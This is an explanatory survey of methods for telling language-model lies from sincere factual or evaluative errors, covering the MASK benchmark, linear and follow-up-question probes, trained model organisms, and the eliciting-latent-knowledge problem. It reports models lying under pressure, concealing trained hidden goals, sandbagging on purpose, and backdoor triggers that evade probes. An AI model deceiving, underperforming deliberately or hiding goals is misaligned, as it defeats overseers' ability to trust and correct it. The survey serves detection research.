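# Detecting False or Harmful Beliefs That a Language Model Sincerely Holds

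## Lies, honest errors and model beliefs

A lie detector for a language model is any method that aims to tell when the model states something it believes to be false. AI safety researchers have built many of them in recent years, mostly because they worry that a capable system might deceive its developers or users. These methods look for a gap between what the model believes and what it says. But a model can also say something false that it believes, either because it has the facts wrong or because it has the facts right but is mistaken about what counts as harm. A person who acts on the answer is no better off than if the model had lied, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Detecting such errors is therefore a different problem from detecting lies, although researchers use much the same tools for both.

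A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then train it further to respond as a helpful assistant. As the network processes a passage, each layer computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. People cannot interpret these numbers by looking at them, but some properties of the text produce regular patterns in them, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one such property. To build a probe for truth, for example, they run many true and false statements through the model, record the activations, and fit a simple function, often just a weighted sum, that separates the true statements from the false ones. They can then use that function to score any new statement.

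### Honesty and truthfulness

As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim consistently when nothing rewards it for saying otherwise, and uses the claim in its reasoning. This doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Honesty means saying what one believes, and truthfulness means saying what is true.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for AI systems, and Evans illustrated it in a call for research proposals. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead answers "round" to do well on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest. *Truthful AI* also describes "strategic delusion", a loophole in any standard that requires only honesty. A system that would gain from asserting a falsehood might come to believe it, and could then assert it honestly. Partly for this reason,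 the paper defines AI lies without mentioning belief, as falsehoods that some process has actively selected for. If training rewards a sales assistant for overstating what a product does, the overstatement is a lie in this sense even when the assistant believes it.

Most later work on detection instead defined lying in terms of belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say that an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false". Others add a condition about intent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome, and explicitly distinguish it from simply being wrong. They also considered the less demanding goal of detecting falsehoods in general, and concluded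 that such a detector would have to be limited to falsehoods the model knows to be false. For example, they would not expect it to notice when a model gives wrong answers about an event that happened after its training data end.

### One wrong answer, four cases

Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. The assistant says they are, but the combination can cause internal bleeding. Quite different states of the model could produce this answer.

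The assistant may know about the bleeding and lie by hiding it, perhaps because the shop that runs it has told it to keep sales up. Or it may believe, from outdated text, that the medicines do not interact. This is a factual error about harm, a false belief about what an action will cause. The assistant may also expect the bleeding, and would describe it correctly if the patient asked what the medicines do, but not regard it as bad, or not as bad enough to make the combination unsafe. This is an evaluative error about harm, a wrong judgment of how bad a correctly predicted consequence is. Finally, the assistant may hold no settled belief and, for example, answer "safe" three times and "unsafe" twice when asked the same question five times.

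| State of the assistant | Belief compared with the output | Belief compared with the facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It knows of the danger and lies | Mismatch: it believes "unsafe" and says "safe" | Match: the belief is correct |
| It wrongly believes the medicines are safe | Match | Mismatch |
| It expects the bleeding but does not count it as harm | Match: "safe" is its real verdict | Match on what the medicines do. The mistake is in the verdict, which facts about bleeding do not settle by themselves |
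| It holds no settled belief | No stable belief to compare | No stable belief to compare, though one can still check the answer itself |

A lie detector can catch only the lie. Checking the facts about the two medicines reveals the factual error. The evaluative error is harder to find because both of these checks can miss it, so a monitor needs a standard of what counts as harm as well as a record of what medicines do. However, an assistant making this error has no reason to hide the bleeding, so a monitor that asks about consequences rather than safety should get a correct answer, which it can then judge by its own standard.

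The factual error and the evaluative error are both sincere errors, in which the model holds a false or harmful belief and states it without intending to mislead. The unsettled case is neither a lie nor a sincere error. It may well be the easiest of the four to spot, because repeating a question exposes it.

### How the MASK benchmark separates the two comparisons

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty and accuracy separately on the same questions. They objected that developers often presented scores on tests such as TruthfulQA as evidence of honesty. TruthfulQA's questions are meant to elicit plausible-sounding misinformation, and a model that knows more does better on such a test whether or not it is inclined to lie.

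MASK contains 1,500 examples. The researchers published 1,000 and held back 500 to check whether developers were tuning their models to the public set. Each example is built around a proposition with one blank to fill in, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 "was" or "was not" above 5%. The researchers have the correct answer (the rate was 11.4%).

*MASK* first establishes what the model believes. It gives the model a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant and asks it directly about a proposition three times. If the answers agree and the proposition is a yes-or-no one, it adds two indirect questions whose answers should fit the first. One example on Scale Labs' *MASK* page is whether visitors can find living woolly mammoths in the San Diego Zoo. If a model consistently says no and its answers to the related questions fit with that, *MASK* counts it as having a belief. If its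 answers vary or contradict each other, the researchers record "no belief".

In a separate conversation, the researchers put the model under pressure with a human-written scenario in which the truth is inconvenient, such as a press statement or a grant proposal that would read better with a different number. The model answers once. A second language model then translates each of the replies into a value for the open slot, and a simple program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the program counts a lie. If they agree, the answer is honest. If the model avoids committing itself, the answer is evasive. The program separately compares the belief with the correct answer to produce the accuracy score. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4% of them.

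Among 30 widely used models, most of the leading ones lied in more than a third of the examples. Grok 2 lied in 63%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most honest of the group, gave a plainly honest answer in a little under half the examples. When the researchers later took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier answer had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, which is decent evidence that the procedure detects more than noise.

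The result that drew most attention is that, across 27 models, those that took more computing power to train were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some of the negative correlation with honesty comes from the way the score works. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of cases, which gives it a score of about 87, against 55.5 for GPT-4o, but it was honest in only 13.9%. In the rest it evaded the question or had no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues dropped the examples in which the model had no belief, the link between scale and dishonesty weakened but did not disappear. They then found no correlation on a stricter version of the score, which counts a single lie in ten attempts against the model.

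Some newer models score much higher. On the ranking that Scale Labs keeps with the 500 private examples, the best scores are now around 96. Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode scores 95.3, and GPT-4.5 Preview scores 56.9. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for the earlier Opus 4.6. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a researcher tested seven newer models and found that accuracy still rises with computing power. Most of the seven are on or below the old downward line for honesty, but two are far more honest than that line predicts. The decline in honesty with scale therefore seems to result from how developers trained particular models. Ren and colleagues had also suggested that design decisions mattered more than raw capability.

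The responses that MASK counts as lies may not all be lies. In one scenario that Smith and colleagues examined, the model guards a secret facility under the White House and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, describing its posture as "ramrod straight", before assuring the President that everything was secure. If the model was writing fiction, it was no more lying than a novelist who writes a character's false statement. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts of this kind, the same model very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The method also assumes that a belief the model expresses under neutral conditions persists in the pressured conversation, but Smith and colleagues found cases, outside MASK, in which a prompt seems to change the belief itself. An apparent lie would then be an honest statement of a new, false belief. Ren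 and colleagues saw this risk and removed prompts that present supposed new evidence, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

In the medicines example, an assistant that wrongly believes the combination is safe, and repeats this under pressure, gets full marks for honesty and loses marks only for accuracy. A model with nothing but false beliefs could score 100 on honesty if it stuck to them. An assistant without a settled belief counts as inaccurate but not as lying. The benchmark doesn't cover the evaluative error, because Ren and colleagues kept only verifiable facts and left out questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated.

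### Do models have beliefs at all?

All of this assumes that a model has beliefs, which a fair number of researchers deny. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, lists Li and Etchemendy, and Bender and colleagues, among the deep sceptics. Evans illustrated the basic worry by asking whether GPT-3, an early model, knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no". A system trained on the writing of millions of people who disagree can produce any of their opinions, and it is not obvious that any of those opinions is its own.

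The empirical objections to attributing beliefs to models are more specific. Researchers have shown that rewording a problem can lead a model to contradictory decisions, that models act against the confidence they report, and that their stated probabilities break the rules of probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) review these findings and reply that all of them also hold for people, and nobody doubts that people have beliefs. This reply seems to show that incoherence does not rule out belief, but it leaves open how much coherence belief requires.

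According to interpretationism, a philosophical position, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Deflating Deflationism* instead defends a modest version of belief attribution by comparing models with animals. We say that a dog believes its owner is at the door without supposing that its belief is the same sort of thing as ours, and the paper argues that we have no reason to be stricter with models. Detection research does not have to settle the matter, but it does need a test that picks out something stable enough to compare with an output or a fact.

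The simplest test of whether a model holds a belief is to ask it more than once. Von Klinski and colleagues take five answers under a neutral instruction and count a stance as the model's "default belief" if it appears consistently. MASK uses a somewhat harder version with three direct and two indirect questions, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass it more often. Repetition alone is weak evidence, though, because a model could reliably give the same answer even if nothing else in its behaviour depended on it.

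Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether a belief predicts other behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For every case they put 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision. Among the decisions were sets of three that come to the same thing for anyone who weighs costs and benefits consistently, for example to act if the chance exceeds one third, to act given that a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, and to accept a bet at two to one. From some of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision a,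 they assumed that

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are constants that they estimated for each prompt. The positive β means that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Some restriction of this kind is essential, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour whatever, and the test would be empty.

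For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of comparisons in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 would be guessing). In the best models, a plain request for a probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers, so asking directly measures their beliefs fairly well. Weak models did much worse, and some of them required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder also let two models write out some reasoning first and then asked for a probability many times. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. A belief may therefore belong partly to a single conversation, and a monitor that questions a fresh copy of the model could miss it.

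This procedure does not require z to be correct. Smolin and Wilder fit z to the model's answers, not to the patients' diagnoses, so a model that is wrong about a patient and consistently acts on its mistake passes the test as easily as one that is right. A definition of belief should allow this if it is to cover sincere error.

A model can answer coherently under calm questioning and still give way in an argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models in branching conversations about basic claims from science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. In the models they tested, they found some line of conversation that led the model to reverse or suspend its commitment to such a claim, although a few newer models held out longer. They read this as evidence that the models lack core beliefs, meaning beliefs that support the rest of a person's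 picture of the world. It is weaker evidence against ordinary beliefs, which people also give up under pressure. Other researchers have devised tests of how deeply a model holds a belief.

A measurement from activations does not have to rely on what the model says it believes. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as one citing an encyclopaedia for the claim that the capital of France is New York. They copied the model's activations as it reasoned into a separate run, whose prompt invited a description of what those activations represented, and counted how often "Paris" or "New York" came out. The difference between the two counts, averaged over layers and positions, indicates which answer dominates. In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 in favour of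 the true answer when the question stood alone, and −0.35 when the prompt simply asserted the false one. The researchers could also steer the final answer by amplifying one candidate inside the network, with success rates between 66.7% and 85.4%. They use "belief" to mean what guides the response, which need not be what the model holds true, so a model that only played along with the false claim would give the same reading as one that had come to believe it.

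Several of these studies deliberately exclude sincere errors. von Klinski and colleagues discard every question that the default assistant gets wrong, because they are testing whether a probe can recover knowledge the model has. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues keep only the factual questions that the model answers correctly by default. MASK includes wrong answers, which Ren and colleagues could identify because they had prepared an answer key. They took most of the key from two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had a person search the web where the two disagreed, so a mistake that both models made could have entered the key unless a reviewer caught it. The patient's conversation about the two medicines has no answer key. The assistant says "safe", will say it again under neutral questioning, and will make other decisions consistent with that answer, so a monitor would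 need something other than the assistant's output to compare the belief with.

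## How lie detectors work

To tell whether the assistant is lying about the two medicines, a lie detector has to use evidence from the assistant, either its activations as it answers or its replies to further questions. This doesn't require looking up what the medicines do.

### A linear probe, step by step

The simplest detector that reads activations is a linear probe, which is built from examples of the model being honest and dishonest. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried two sets of examples. The first contains pairs of identical simple statements, one following an instruction to be honest and the other following an instruction to be deceptive. The second contains responses to short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

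The researchers run every example through the model and record the activations at one layer. For each token (a word or part of a word) this gives a list h of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The probe gives that point a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights of the same length as h. The product w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and the constant b shifts every score by the same amount. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score rises as the activations move along it.

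Researchers use the labeled examples to choose w and b, without changing the model itself. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability of dishonesty, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the dishonest examples minus the average activation of the honest ones.

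To judge a new response, the researchers average s over its tokens and compare the result with a threshold. The threshold depends on the false-alarm rate they will accept. For a rate of 1%, they score many ordinary conversations unrelated to deception and pick the score that only 1% of them exceed. A lower false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, so the probe misses more lies.

The AUROC, a common measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random dishonest response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama 3.3 70B in settings quite unlike the training examples, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat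 responses by mistake, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. One reason it might be is that when deception is rare, most alarms are false. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would flag at most 99 of the 100 deceptive ones, along with about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

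The reported catch rate may also be too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary conversations, even though a response's score is the average over its tokens. When they set the threshold using these averages instead, the catch rate on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, but acting on the scores requires a threshold.

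### Asking the model about its answer

Someone who uses a model through a company's website cannot read the model's activations. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, therefore built a detector that needs only the model's replies. After a statement that may be a lie, they ask 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each in a fresh copy of the conversation so that the answers do not influence one another. The questions are unrelated to the suspected lie. One asks whether Venezuela is in Asia, and another is in a made-up language. A logistic regression then estimates from the answers the probability that the statement was a lie.

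The researchers trained the detector on truths and lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, and it distinguished new examples of the same kind almost perfectly. It did less well, with an AUROC of 0.76, when the model lied to reach a goal, for instance while playing a salesperson selling a phone whose battery runs down quickly. The researchers do not know why answers to nonsense questions should reveal a lie. Asking "Did you just lie?" did not help, because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

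Cooney and colleagues ask a model directly whether it lied, and train a probe on its activations as it answers. They instruct the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They ask it which country a famous city is in, and keep only the cases in which it answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Then they ask whether it lied in its last message, and record the activations at the word "yes" or "no", discarding any honest run that ends in a false confession. An honest model and a liar that doubles down both say "no", so the probe has to use some other difference in the activations to distinguish them.

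They tested the "did you lie?" probe, the linear probe, the unrelated questions and a fourth method on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). In the fourth method, a second language model reads the transcript, including any reasoning the first model wrote before answering, and judges whether the first model lied. They paired the test questions with 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that induce honesty. All four methods worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, was 0.84 for the linear probe and 0.82 for the "did you lie?" probe.

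### Models that researchers train to lie

In these tests, prompts led the models to lie. Safety researchers worry more about a model that has acquired an aim in training and conceals it without being prompted to. They have few good examples of such models, so they train models to have a known flaw and call them model organisms.

A model organism is a fair test of a lie detector only if it lies. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. If it still believes that the sky is blue, it is lying. But it may have come to believe the claim, which makes it a sincere error, or it may produce the words as a reflex that doesn't express any belief. Smith and colleagues compare such reflexes with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The owner wrongly believes that the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may be unaware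 of this.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most had internalised the beliefs their tests assume they hold. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these teams, which had trained models to underperform on purpose, wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The evidence is strongest for a family of models that treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Even in this family, the version meant to assume the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new tasks.

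They then trained 13 organisms that reason about their secret in writing before they answer. When a user asked one of them to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it said it had no information. On new tasks where gender mattered, organisms of this kind showed the trained assumption in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. This is decent evidence of a belief, since the models use it in their reasoning, but the need for such evidence limits the test. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must find out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection, so they can only include lies that some method can expose.

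Even so, the detectors did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies from the same base models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

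The linear probe still scores a lie higher than an honest answer three times out of four, but the threshold set on ordinary chat doesn't suit these conversations, so the probe classifies answers barely better than chance. The second model, which reads the written reasoning, did best, at 0.82. However, this method had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues selected the lies by looking for the hidden belief in that same reasoning.

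The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt alone, the linear probe still scored at chance, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training weakened the signal it uses.

### The same denial from two models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results from most of the same organisms. They tried to detect "knowing falsehoods". A response contains one if it asserts something that the model believes to be false, given everything earlier in the conversation. The definition does not mention intent, and a knowing falsehood may be true. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that the two medicines are safe together, and a shop tells it to call the combination dangerous so that customers will buy something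 else. Its warning is correct but is still a knowing falsehood. A perfect detector would flag this warning, but would not flag the assistant's false claim that the combination is safe, because the assistant believes it.

They trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts. Nearly all of these contain enough evidence, or a well-known enough fact, to settle what the model should believe. For instance, a transcript may include a search result that the assistant then misreports. Their strongest probes are more complex than a weighted sum. One is a small neural network that takes activations from six layers and many tokens together as input. They then tested whether the probes work when a reader cannot tell from the transcript who is lying.

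In one test, two model organisms both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. The researchers removed the written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the transcripts alone which denials were lies. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false alarm rate.

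However, the two organisms are different networks, so their activations might differ for reasons unrelated to belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by also making comparisons within a single model. They asked each of eight organisms about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, and for five of them the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. The denials in this test are about different goals, so the probe might be responding to the subject instead. Each comparison avoids the other's weakness, and together they make it fairly likely that the probes detect something close to belief. The researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the written reasoning, which probably removed some hard cases.

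A much simpler method did about as well as the neural-network probe. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and to a denial when asked a follow-up question. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. So even when a model always denies having a goal, these probabilities can still distinguish its true denials from its false ones.

The lie detector's AUROC was only 63% on a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. Several checks suggested that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal of underperforming when asked about it. The AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the model's own underperformance.

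Another model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaves normally with users of the free version. It denies having this goal to both groups. The probe separated its lies to business customers from honest denials almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the model is sincerely wrong about itself, and the probe does not flag the error. However, they had less independent evidence for this belief than in the mathematics case, and inferring it from the low score would assume that the probe works.

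### Would a sincere error escape?

Lie detectors may miss a model's sincere errors. A lie detector responds to a gap between what a model believes and what it says. In a sincere error, the model says what it believes, so there is no gap to detect. This reasoning is valid, so it fails only if detectors don't work this way or if sincere errors sometimes do involve a gap.

Many existing detectors seem to respond partly or entirely to something other than a gap between what a model believes and what it says. In the paired examples used for one of the linear probes, the statement is true in both copies, so the "dishonest" copy contains an instruction to lie but no falsehood. A probe can learn to recognise the effect of that instruction, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many earlier probes largely track whether a response complies with instructions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight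 in Preference Learning* (2026) compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones from two Llama models. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from them. Part of the reason may be a shortage of spontaneous lies in training, since they made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses from the smaller model and 122 of the 2,928 from the larger one.

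The detector based on unrelated questions appears to measure a model's disposition to lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that its output correlated with the model's probability of lying in its next answers, with coefficients between 0.84 and 0.96. The detector could flag a conversation that contained an instruction to lie but no lie yet, and it could miss a lie if the model had since been told to tell the truth.

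These findings weaken the argument as a description of today's detectors, but they give little reason to expect that detectors will catch sincere errors. An assistant that wrongly believes the medicines are safe hasn't been told to lie and isn't inclined to lie in its next answer, so a detector that looks for either an instruction or an inclination to lie would also miss the error.

A sincere error matches what the model believes by definition, but researchers differ on which of the model's beliefs count. Cooney and colleagues call a false statement a lie only if the model knows it is false in that conversation. Some other researchers call it a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. For example, an assistant might correctly say in a pharmacology quiz that a drug combination can cause bleeding, yet believe the combination is harmless when chatting with a patient who cites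 an old leaflet. If it tells the patient the combination is harmless, that is a sincere error under the first definition and a lie under the second. Under either definition, a probe that reads only the patient's conversation may not detect the belief the model expressed in the quiz.

The evaluative error has a similar borderline case. If the assistant expects bleeding but considers that safe, it states its belief when it says "safe". But if it also knows that the patient takes "safe" to mean "will not cause bleeding", it is saying something it knows to be false in the patient's sense. A lie detector might then detect the difference between what the assistant believes and what it tells the patient.

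A language model can output a falsehood by chance, without lying or being sincerely mistaken. The model gives every possible next token a score, and software often picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that this can produce a false word even when the true one scored higher. The output then conflicts with the model's scores, although nothing in the model selected the falsehood. A detector that looks for such a conflict might flag the output, and the alarm would be useful even though the model had not lied.

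Very few experiments have directly tested whether lie detectors classify honest mistakes as honest. Pacchiardi and colleagues took models that were answering truthfully and replaced their correct answers with wrong ones. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it does not simply respond to false statements. But this is not quite a test of sincere error, because the models knew the right answers and had not made the mistakes themselves.

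Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, came closer. He trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early model, to answer simple questions correctly but to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger word appeared. He trained another copy only on the wrong answers. Both give the same false replies, but only the first has also learned the right ones. For each reply he measured how much of the activations' structure lies outside their eight main directions:

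R = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σ's, in descending order, are the singular values, which measure how strongly the activations extend in each direction. For the smaller version of GPT-2, R averaged 0.165 when the first copy gave its triggered false answers and 0.076 when it answered correctly. For the copy that was simply wrong, it was 0.077. On this measure, the wrong model looked almost exactly like an honest one, as the argument predicts.

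However, the evidence is limited. Nyoma tested two models, with 117 million and 345 million parameters, on about twenty questions. The triggered prompts contain an extra word, and he notes that R can rise with the length of the text. He repeated another comparison with prompts of equal length, but not this one. The copy trained on wrong answers may also have retained some knowledge of the right ones from GPT-2's earlier training on a large amount of text. In a later test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, genuine mistakes also raised R somewhat, perhaps because the model was unsure of them. A detector based on R might therefore catch some errors the model is unsure of, but not those it makes confidently.

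If the argument is right, a lie detector flagging a false statement is evidence that the model doesn't sincerely believe it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on 90 politically sensitive questions to which models developed in China often give the Chinese government's position. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. This suggests that the models know their false answers are false. But another language model had labelled the answers by whether they were true, not by whether the tested model believed them, and the probes might be responding to the style of official statements.

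In a more direct comparison, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that a model trained to justify its hostility largely escaped probes that caught an equally hostile one. The argument predicts this result, but the evidence is weak. One of the probes also flagged the honest baseline model in 33% to 83% of cases, depending on the layers used, so it means little that the self-justifying model scored much like the honest one. The experiment also used a toy task and small models, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters.

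The same paper proves that no efficient probe can detect such a model meaningfully better than chance, if the trigger for the harmful behaviour is as complex as a cryptographic function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Haralambiev did not show that training produces such triggers, and lists the question as open. The no-gap argument does not need this theorem, because it depends on what a detector compares, not on how hard the computation is. Even if an assistant's mistake about the two medicines is simple, a detector that compares only the assistant's belief with its answer will find that they agree.

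## Eliciting latent knowledge

One could try to find out what an assistant knows about the two medicines instead of testing whether it is lying about them. Researchers call this eliciting latent knowledge, where latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally, whether or not it reports it. This could reveal more than lies, because a model may fail to report something it knows without intending to mislead.

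### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and its standard example.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It operates the vault's many sensors and mechanisms in ways too complicated for the owners to follow, but they can watch the room through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

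A video can look good even though the diamond is gone. For example, some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict what the camera will show, the predictor has to take the tampering into account in its computation, so in this sense it knows about the theft, but the video it outputs just shows a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train it is to use easy cases, in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. But two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The "human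 simulator" predicts what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favour either. When the thief uses a picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

If the people who label the easy cases sometimes make mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator does not.

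None of this requires an intent to deceive. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about objective facts, such as where the diamond is, partly to avoid having to establish what the system was trying to do or whether it was lying.

### Training strategies and counterexamples

They looked for a better way to train the reporter by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it could produce a bad reporter. One coherent counterexample defeats a strategy, even if the situation is unlikely, because they wanted a method that would still work for systems far more capable than people. In most of the counterexamples, the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. It can be used to calculate how probable each value is given the evidence. Real models are messier, but a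 method meant to work for any model has to work for one that reasons with a Bayes net.

One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video with what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, an observer may not think of that one, and a reporter that imitates the observer will give the wrong answer. However, a reporter could imitate an observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses, and it would do as well in training as the direct translator. This reporter still reasons only with human knowledge, so it would fail to detect the AI system later exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows.

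The builder can also penalise reporters for using a lot of computation. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But translation takes more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not necessarily take more. If the predictor tracks trillions of variables, and the diamond's location depends on a great many of them, simulating the person could take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample was less conclusive than the others. There might be a set of training questions that require so much reasoning that the simulator always uses more computation than the translator, though they did not know how to construct one.

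A more elaborate proposal penalises reporters that depend on late steps of the predictor's computation. The predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera shows, and the human simulator needs the video. The counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor computes whether the thief takes it. The penalty would then favour a reporter that gives the answer people will believe.

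Every strategy in the report failed on at least one counterexample. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that this worst-case version of the problem has a solution.

### When the model's concepts do not match ours

If the predictor has information that the people labeling the cases lack, they could try to learn it. In the most ambitious version, they would adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos and use it to label the hard cases. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world.

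Some mismatches are easy to bridge. A person may think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. A translator can find the point that contains the diamond and check which of the person's descriptions covers that point. Translation is much harder if the predictor works with patterns that people would not recognise as concepts, the possibility that most worried the researchers. A correct translation may still exist, but it isn't clear how people would identify it. If they searched for a reporter whose answers looked right to them, they might end up with the human simulator again.

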